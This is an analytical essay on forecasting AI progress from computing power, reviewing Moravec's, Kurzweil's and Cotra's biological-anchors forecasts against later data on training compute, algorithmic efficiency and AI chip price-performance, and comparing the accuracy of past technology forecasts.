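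Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of compute around the 2020s. Their forecasts differed greatly in accuracy because Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed was 100 to 200 times Moravec's.

Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was more accurate than his forecast for $1,000 computers. In 2005 he expected a supercomputer to reach 10,000 trillion calculations per second by about 2013, and Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011. Supercomputer builders could add performance by spending more on chips each year, which a fixed $1,000 budget ruled out.

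Audits of Kurzweil's wider record differ widely. In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86 percent in total. A much stricter count of predictions on a Wikipedia list found 7 percent accurate. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade about a hundred predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019. On average they rated roughly a quarter true or weakly true and two-thirds false or weakly false.

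Part of the difference comes from who did the grading. Kurzweil decided how to divide his text into separate predictions, and he gave himself credit for those that came true a year or two late. Armstrong's volunteers had no stake in the result, but they graded predictions for a later and harder target year. All these audits cover education, medicine and the arts as well as computer speeds, so their percentages do not measure Kurzweil's skill at forecasting price-performance.

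### From a fast enough computer to human-level AI

Moravec also claimed that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. His main evidence was that AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while the field made little progress. Computers got cheaper in those years, but AI researchers could also afford to spend less on each one. After 1990 their machines became much faster, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars.

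Hanson objected that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and image analysis, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought progress there depended on computing speed. In other fields, they thought a lack of knowledge held programs back, and faster hardware might not help. Another commenter, Włodzisław Duch, recalled that "not much came out of" Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines capable of enormous numbers of logical inferences per second.

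Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made the broadest version of the objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set it out as an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988. The arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

- how much compute is available
- how much people know about building AI
- how much compute AI requires at each level of that knowledge

Forecasters can graph computing power, but they know little about how much of it a mind requires or how to build one, and Yudkowsky argued that ignorance of either is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. The brain's speed indicates only how much computation evolution needed when working with slow, noisy parts. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a computer might do more efficiently in sequence. Engineers with enough knowledge could therefore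 build a mind with less compute than a brain uses, while engineers without it might fail even with far more.

The fictional Moravec replies that evolution is unintelligent, so people with as much compute should be able to match its results. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders.

The history of supercomputers supports part of this. They passed Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain in 2002 and his 1998 figure in 2005, and human-level AI did not follow at once. However, Yudkowsky attributed to Moravec a forecast of human-level AI in about 2010, which is easier to refute than the one Moravec made. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this reading uncharitable, since 2010 was Moravec's date for a $10 million supercomputer. Other readers quoted a passage in *Mind Children* that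 predicted "human equivalence" within 40 years, or by 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen added that Moravec treated cheap compute as a precondition, and that researchers would still need time to make use of it.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so if progress comes from these inputs, compute deserves more attention. More compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments.

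Christiano used computer chess to compare the contributions of hardware and software. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner. With modern hardware, they could have won while spending more than 1,000 times less on hardware. By that measure hardware had contributed more. But Christiano noted that software had contributed more by the standard of play in 2015, which the old programs could hardly reach on any amount of hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, noted that researchers' knowledge keeps growing even if their number stays the same, so steady staffing does not mean that software stopped improving.

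Shulman's argument answers the suggestion that hardware trends are beside the point, but it does not supply Yudkowsky's missing third quantity. It gives a reason to expect rapid progress while compute is growing quickly, with no particular reason for human-level AI to arrive when a computer reaches the brain's speed. (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the main target of Yudkowsky's essay, also uses brain estimates, but for the compute needed to train an AI.)

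The evidence that compute matters has grown stronger since 2010. Our World in Data attributes much of the recent progress in AI to larger systems, trained on more data with more compute. But that progress did not happen on $1,000 computers. In 1998 Moravec asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person. David Villa, a reader, suggested that proving it possible would be reason enough. Moravec answered that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people thought it would pay off.

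Companies have since spent that much. Our World in Data estimates that training Grok 3, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, took 460 billion petaFLOP. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed would need about 146,000 years to do that much arithmetic. Moravec had described a similar arrangement, in which large computers "at the factory" would do the learning and cheaper ones in robots would run copies of the result. He guessed that the factory's computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robots'.

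The compute used to train notable AI systems has grown 4.6-fold a year since 2010, while GPU speed per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years, or grown about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the growth in training compute therefore came from larger budgets and longer training runs, which a forecast of what $1,000 would buy did not include.

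## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and AI hardware since

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of 2020 did include budgets. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford enough compute to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, needed four estimates:

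- how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020
- how quickly better methods would reduce that amount
- how much compute a dollar would buy
- how many dollars a developer would spend on one training run

### From brains to a date

Nobody knew how much compute the training would take, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology and gave each a weight. The table follows Epoch AI's summary of her report. FLOP here means the total number of arithmetic operations, not a speed.

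| Anchor | What sets the amount of compute | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
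| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. The horizon is the amount of experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether an adjustment helped. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while running a company might take years to judge. For these anchors, the compute needed is roughly

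$$C = F \times H \times D$$

where F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds and D is the number of training examples. Cotra called H one of her largest uncertainties, and the table shows why, since the long horizon anchor needs 100,000 times as much compute as the short one.

The other three estimates were trends. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold gain. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, with a limit on the total gain.

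The medium horizon anchor shows how these trends combine. In 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. By 2040, lower prices would multiply that amount by 64 and higher spending by about 180, bringing it to 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Ten halvings would cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A developer in 2040 could therefore afford about a sixth of the required compute, and could afford all of it in about 2044.

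Cotra did this for a range of values around each anchor and weighted the results. The model gave an 8 percent chance that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median date to 2050.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. This moved the middle date forward from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

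### The report card

Both models measure progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used the results to assess Cotra's forecast too, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute but had underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30 percent a year instead of about 200 percent.

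By Alexander's figures, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years the difference becomes enormous:

$$3.6^5 \approx 600 \qquad 10.7^5 \approx 140{,}000$$

The second result is about 230 times the first. At the slower rate, AI developers would need more than nine years to make five years' worth of progress.

The figure of 3.6 looks too high, however. Alexander gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical compute alone, and Cotra's own trends multiply to much less. Crox put the expected growth at about 2.5-fold. The table below converts Cotra's doubling times into yearly growth and compares the results with measurements from Crox, Alexander and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026).

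| Yearly growth in | Cotra's trend from 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.4-fold | 2.5- to 3.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Physical compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | about 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | 10.7- to 12-fold |

If effective compute grew 2.4-fold a year, it would rise about 80-fold in five years, and the shortfall would be a factor of about 1,700. Spending accounts for part of the shortfall. Some of the extra money went on longer training runs, which Alexander counts separately and Cotra and Davidson left out.

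The comparison is also slightly unfair to Cotra, because most of the measurements cover years before 2025, and she expected spending to grow very quickly until then and more slowly afterwards. So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these totals also cover experiments and serving customers. For example, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, while training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million.

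Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with the measured growth rates. In Crox's version, those rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, only about half of the change. The rest came from Crox's judgement, which is much harder to check than a growth rate, that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. That judgement lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

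### Two errors that cancelled out

Cotra's forecast for 2025 is easier to score because it is numerical. She expected the largest training run to use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Cotra's forecast was only 13 percent lower than that estimate. GPT-3, the leading language model when she was writing, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so she correctly predicted a more than thousandfold increase in five years.

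But Cotra reached her forecast by assuming a price for computing that was much too high and a budget that was too large. In 2022 she multiplied her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by almost ten (*Two year update on my personal AI timelines*). She had used NVIDIA's V100 chip as her reference, but its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to keep their chips busy about half the time, up from a third. Multiplying these three factors, using the midpoint of each range, gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4.

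The revision implies 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025. A $26,000 H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed for four years would provide roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity and the rest of the machine.

| For 2025 | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1 to 0.2 |
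| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $120 million to $400 million | 2.5 to 8 |
| Compute in the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.87 |

The lower cost comes from dividing Grok 3's compute by the revised price, and the higher cost is the estimate for GPT-4.5. A tenfold error in the price of compute equals about eight years of improvement at Cotra's doubling time. She forecast the rate of improvement reasonably well but started from the wrong price. A forecaster who looked up what large buyers were paying in 2020 could have avoided most of the error.

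Other forecasters did worse with more recent information. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their answers with Cotra's. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had already spent more by 2023. They also expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. The questions were not identical, since the superforecasters were asked about retail prices, while Cotra's forecast allowed for bulk discounts and chips better suited to AI. Using their answers in Cotra's model moved the middle date to about 2090.

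They were closer than Cotra on algorithms. They expected the compute needed to recognise images to a fixed standard to halve every 1.6 years, which is progress of 54 percent a year, still far below 200 percent.

### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which had won the field's main contest in 2012. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute needed to reach that accuracy had halved about every 16 months.

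That is 68 percent a year, twice the rate Cotra used. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at the image test, while nobody could measure progress towards transformative AI in the same way. A transformative system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her argument was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Still, about two-thirds of the error (on a logarithmic scale) came from the image-recognition data, not from her adjustment. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements.

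Newer estimates are higher, but they differ. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running language models rather than training them. They used prices from April 2024 onwards to calculate the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. For the best-value models, this cost fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked separately at open models, which any company can run and sell. They then divided the fall in cost for open models by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from algorithms.

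The rate depended on the quality required. On a set of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. That fits Alexander's explanation of Cotra's error. A single rate for "algorithmic progress" may therefore be an average of very different rates.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The choice between these rates matters a great deal over five years:

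| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, typical value | 1.3-fold | 4-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.68-fold | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI's rate in the report card | 3-fold | 240-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 7,800-fold |

Such large gains are hard to trace to particular inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an analysis in which five well-known refinements to language models, including better ways of encoding word order and splitting text into pieces, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Some inventions help only large models, so their value depends on how much compute a developer has. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency, as Cotra and Davidson did, is therefore only an approximation.

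Public estimates of training compute can also be wrong. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the compute used to train recent models credit hardware with some of the progress that came from algorithms.

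Kaplan's account conflicts with Alexander's, which attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 mainly to giant data centres. Part of the disagreement may be about how compute is used. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods. A company can therefore spend far more on compute each year without putting it all into one training run. Cotra's forecast for the largest run of 2025 was accurate, but the size of that run has become a poorer guide to the ability of the best models.

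### What Cotra's record is evidence for

Cotra's largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress, which is a rate, like price-performance. The error is therefore little evidence about whether designs are harder to forecast than quantities, but it does support the narrower claim that hardware prices are easier to forecast than improvements in software. Her price trend held up better than her algorithmic one, which she did not expect. She had read none of the chip industry's technical forecasts and interviewed no hardware experts, and she considered her hardware prices "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers, as Hadshar records.

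Cotra's main forecast about the design of AI systems has done well. She put an 80 percent chance on producing transformative AI by scaling up the deep learning methods of 2020, which train large neural networks on a lot of data. When she reviewed the forecast in 2022, she concluded that deep learning had "broadly continued to scale up well". Alexander reached the same conclusion in 2026. Yudkowsky had expected researchers to find something new that would make such calculations useless.

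The nearest thing to it came in 2024, when developers trained models to spend much more compute reasoning before they answer. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count, while some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that it was exactly what he had in mind. The new models are still large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of compute. Cotra's bet won't be settled until someone builds transformative AI, but she would have lost it by now if deep learning had stopped improving.

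A more practical weakness was that the model used a single value for each trend instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out in 2022 that this made its results too confident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. An error in the anchors would have mattered less than their enormous range suggests. If compute grows 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the compute needed shifts the forecast date by 2.6 years, and at 10.7-fold growth by one year.

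### What a dollar buys now

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years implies growth of 32 percent a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's earlier finding for GPUs. The superforecasters' 4.1 years implies 18 percent. If the current rate lasted ten years, performance per dollar would be 3.4 times as high as Cotra's trend predicts.

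The two Epoch AI estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The earlier one covered GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including those for video games. The newer one covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. It also multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't appear twice as fast just because its precision is halved.

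The newer estimate covers only three years, and progress was uneven over that period. Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Someone extrapolating in mid-2024 from the previous 18 months would have expected almost no progress. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the growth rate is 36 to 66 percent, and the lower end is close to Cotra's figure.

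Government policy affects the average too. In early 2025 about a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA sold in China to comply with American export rules. It delivered only a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

### Rival chips

Cotra did not specify which kind of chip would supply the compute. She expected a one-time sixfold gain within five to ten years from adapting chips better to deep learning. A factor of about three would come from moving data shorter distances, and a factor of about two from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. For the longer term, she mentioned optical, three-dimensional, reversible and quantum computing. All 24 chips in Epoch AI's data are conventional silicon, but they use several competing designs.

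The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the last quarter of 2025, the latest quarter with complete sales figures. The shares of performance come from multiplying each chip's sales by its performance per dollar.

| Chips | Spending | Share of spending | Share of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs (H100, H200, GB200 and GB300) | $48.2 billion | 80% | 73% |
| Google's TPU v6e | $1.6 billion | 3% | 7% |
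| Amazon's Trainium2 | $1.3 billion | 2% | 4% |
| Others, including AMD, Huawei and other TPUs | $9.0 billion | 15% | 16% |

A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for the multiplications in neural networks. The TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, which equals more than two years of progress at 49 percent a year. However, Epoch AI prices the v6e at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, but the data does not yet include those sales. If many buyers switched to TPUs, the average performance per dollar could jump without any new chip, though by less than 2.5 times once Google added its own margin.

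Other designs depart further from the GPU. Most try to reduce the time and energy that a chip spends fetching data from separate memory:

- **Wafer-scale chips.** Cerebras makes one processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into dozens of chips. The data stays on the wafer, but its manufacturer, TSMC, had to develop a special process to connect the parts.
- **Chips with fast built-in memory.** Groq keeps a model in SRAM, the kind of memory that processors use for caches. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so a large model needs many chips.
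- **Memory that calculates.** The company d-Matrix does arithmetic in or beside the memory, much as Berkeley's researchers proposed in 1997.
- **Chips for one model.** Taalas builds a particular AI model into the circuits. This saves the work of loading the model, but the chip cannot switch to a different one.

Epoch AI's data leaves out Cerebras and Groq, and complete figures for 2026 are not available, so the market shares of these designs are unknown. However, NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and in May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly discussing buying chips from Fractile, which also puts SRAM beside the processor. Groq's and Fractile's chips are designed to run trained models, so GPUs could lose much of that work and still do most of the training.

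The number of chip designs may grow as AI makes them cheaper to develop. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. An AI program now does it overnight on one GPU. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, expects AI to cut the time needed to design a whole chip from about 18 months to weeks. If design took only a few weeks, it could make sense to build a chip for a single AI model, because the model would be less likely to be obsolete before the chip was ready.

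## Is the comparison fair?

The forecasters discussed so far include chipmakers, academics, journalists and futurists, who looked between five and about 27 years ahead. The table below lists their main forecasts by date. A plus sign means the forecaster expected too much or expected it too soon. The table compares the forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Burger with GPUs.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Quantity | Error, orders of magnitude | Error, years | Named design, and whether it prevailed on time |
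|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 11 | Transistors | +0.08 | +0.5 | Four processors on a chip: no |
| Intel, 1989 | 11 | Clock speed | −0.78 | −3 | – |
| Tanenbaum, 1992 | 5 | Speed of an ordinary computer | −0.18 | −1 | SPARC: no |
| Pasadena workshop, 1994 | 19 to 20 | First petaflop | −1.1 | −5 to −6 | Optical and perhaps superconducting parts: no |
| Chip industry roadmap, 1994 | 16 | Transistors | −0.16 | −1 | Seven rival designs of 1997: one prevailed |
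| Yu, 1996 | 10 | Transistors | +0.08 | +0.5 | One processor doing ever more per cycle: partly |
| Slater, 1997 | – | – | – | – | IA-64: no |
| Moravec, 1998 | about 27 | Speed per $1,000 | 0.0 | 0 | New devices in place of ordinary transistors: no |
| Strohmaier, 1999 | 10 | First petaflop | −0.3 | −1 | – |
| Sterling and Bergman, 1999 | 5 | – | – | – | Superconducting HTMT machine: no |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20 | Speed per $1,000 | +3.2 | +26 | Three-dimensional circuits: no |
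| Sohi, about 2000 | 10 | Speed on one sequential program | +0.9 | +12 | Four to eight cores: yes |
| ITRS, 2001 | 9 | Transistors | 0.0 | 0 | – |
| ITRS, 2001 | 9 | Clock speed | +0.54 | never reached | – |
| Intel, 2001 | 6 | Clock speed | +0.82 | never reached | – |
| Stevens, 2001 | 9 | Peak speed of a supercomputer | +0.04 | 0 | Conventional processors in large numbers: yes |
| Burger, 2005 | 7 | Operations per second on a chip | −0.2 | −1 | 256 small processors at 8 GHz: no |
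| Borkar and colleagues, 2007 | 10 | – | – | – | Hundreds of cores: no |
| Kogge's group, 2008 | 12 | First exaflop | +0.3 | +2 | Identical simple cores: partly |
| Cotra, 2020 | 5 | Compute per dollar | −0.7 to −1.0 | −6 to −8 | – |

Of the 17 forecasts in the table that include a quantity, ten were within a factor of three, and the median error was a factor of two. Excluding the seven rival designs, 13 forecasts named a design. Two of those designs prevailed, two partly prevailed and nine did not.

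Part of that gap comes from counting components as designs. The Pasadena workshop, Moravec and Kurzweil were mainly wrong about components, which are not strictly architecture. Without those three, two of the design forecasts were right, two were partly right and six were wrong. The table also leaves out some successes, such as Intel's forecast that new processors would have to run old software and AMD's forecast that GPUs would do most of a supercomputer's arithmetic. The 17 quantities are not independent tests either, since most of the forecasters were extending the same trend in chips.

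### Evidence from other technologies

Larger collections of forecasts offer a check on these cases. The best known is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It lists 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts grade the list.

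The panel graded each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 ("Okay") or lower, and about 45 percent did, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The panel gave some of its best grades to the business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of its worst to human hibernation. When Albright divided the list into nine fields, about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

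This supports the idea that computing is unusually predictable, but it doesn't separate quantities from designs. For example, "pervasive business use of computers" is neither a speed nor an architecture. Muehlhauser, who was studying long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, raised other problems. Nobody had asked a second group of experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to know how many of the successes were obvious at the time. Vague wording also made some forecasts difficult to grade. Finally, Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the items, which was badly overconfident if they meant it as a probability.

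*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), a study for the US Defense Department, compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The sample contained 310 verifiable forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Quantitative methods were the most accurate, especially on timing, while experts named the most events that eventually happened. Intel's plan for four processors on a chip fits that pattern, since it came true, but seven years late.

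Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but Fye and colleagues could not explain this from their data. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, which for a ten-year forecast is no more than three years early or late. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did.

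A later study by the same research group, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), also found that quantitative methods did best, but found no effect of the time horizon. It applied the 30 percent rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to space technology. Success rates stayed between 33 and 36 percent across time horizons. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those from expert opinion.

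This is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it appears, because the forecasts came from only 16 documents. Half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report on space, which got 19 of 28 right. Without that report, the success rate falls to 19 of 52, or 37 percent, slightly below the rate for qualitative trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study. The difference between methods may therefore largely reflect differences between a few groups of authors.

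Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar advantage for information technology. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a novel. A forecast earned full marks if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. Forecasts about sensors, communications and command systems averaged 0.87 out of 1, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti pointed out that they had not counted technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. The table above has the same gap. Most forecasters missed the GPU's takeover of parallel computing, but the table does not show this as an error.

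### How large an error to expect

A quantity with a long price history allows a much better test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so if a bad year leaves the cost above its trend, the forecaster projects from the higher cost and does not expect it to return to the old trend.

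To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value and adds τ times the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error, with K known, is

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from misjudging the drift, which adds more error with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the length of the forecast, τ, equals the number of years of data, m, so a ten-year forecast from ten years of data has twice the squared error of one made with the true drift.

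Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. They made forecasts from each past year in their data, using only the costs of the preceding few years, and compared them with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The model fitted well once they allowed each shock to carry over partly into the following year, with a strength θ of 0.63. For long forecasts, this carry-over multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)² ÷ (1 + θ²), or 1.9.

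Their data on the price of a transistor can serve as an example. It fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, with K = 0.24, over 37 yearly changes. In ten years the price should fall by a factor of $e^{5}$, or 148. The typical error is

$$0.24 \times \sqrt{1.9 \times \left(10 + \frac{100}{37}\right)} \approx 1.18$$

which is a factor of 3.3, or half an order of magnitude. The chance that the true fall lies between 45-fold and 480-fold is about two in three. A forecaster with only five past changes to work from would have a typical error of a factor of six.

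The same calculation for two other technologies gives a less flattering picture of computing:

| | Transistor | DRAM | Solar module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fall in log cost | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Size of shocks (K) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Past changes (m) | 37 | 36 | 33 |
| Forecast fall over ten years | 148-fold | 90-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Typical error, as a factor | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
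| The same error in years | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.5 |

The prices of transistors and memory are harder to forecast than the price of solar modules if the error is measured as the ratio between the forecast and actual prices. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Computing is easier to forecast if the error is measured in years, because a fast trend soon makes up for a large error in price. People who call computing predictable are usually thinking of when it will reach a given price.

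The model also helps distinguish bad luck from bad method. With the transistor figures, it gives a typical error of 0.8 orders of magnitude for a 20-year forecast. Kurzweil, who expected the trend to accelerate, was off by 3.2 orders of magnitude. That is four times the typical error, so ordinary variation around a steady trend is unlikely to explain it.

Engineers often use a different rule, the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared it with the simple time trend on 51 technologies. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate, even though the test used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

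The two rules agree because cumulative production tends to grow at a steady exponential rate, so its log rises by about the same amount each year. For transistors, the log of cumulative production rose by 0.582 a year, and log cost fell by 0.849 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a fall in log cost of 0.494 a year, almost exactly the 0.498 measured directly. The rules would disagree if production suddenly slowed. If making more chips is what lowers the cost, a forecast based on time alone depends on sales continuing to grow at the old rate.

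### Objections to the scoring

A logarithmic scale makes large errors look small. The 2008 exascale design needed 67 megawatts instead of the permitted 20, which is only half an order of magnitude but would have more than tripled the electricity bill. An error that size would keep a buyer with a fixed budget from building the machine. The scale makes more sense for forecasting dates, because an error of a factor of three in transistor price shifts the date by little more than two years. That reasoning doesn't apply to the clock speed forecasts, because clock speeds never reached the forecast level.

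It may also be unfair to compare picking one of seven designs with guessing a quantity to within a factor of three. A random pick among seven designs is right 14 percent of the time. If a quantity is known only to lie within a range of three orders of magnitude, a random guess will be within a factor of three of the truth about 30 percent of the time. The two tests would be equally hard if the permitted error were a factor of about 1.6, because the window would then cover a seventh of the range.

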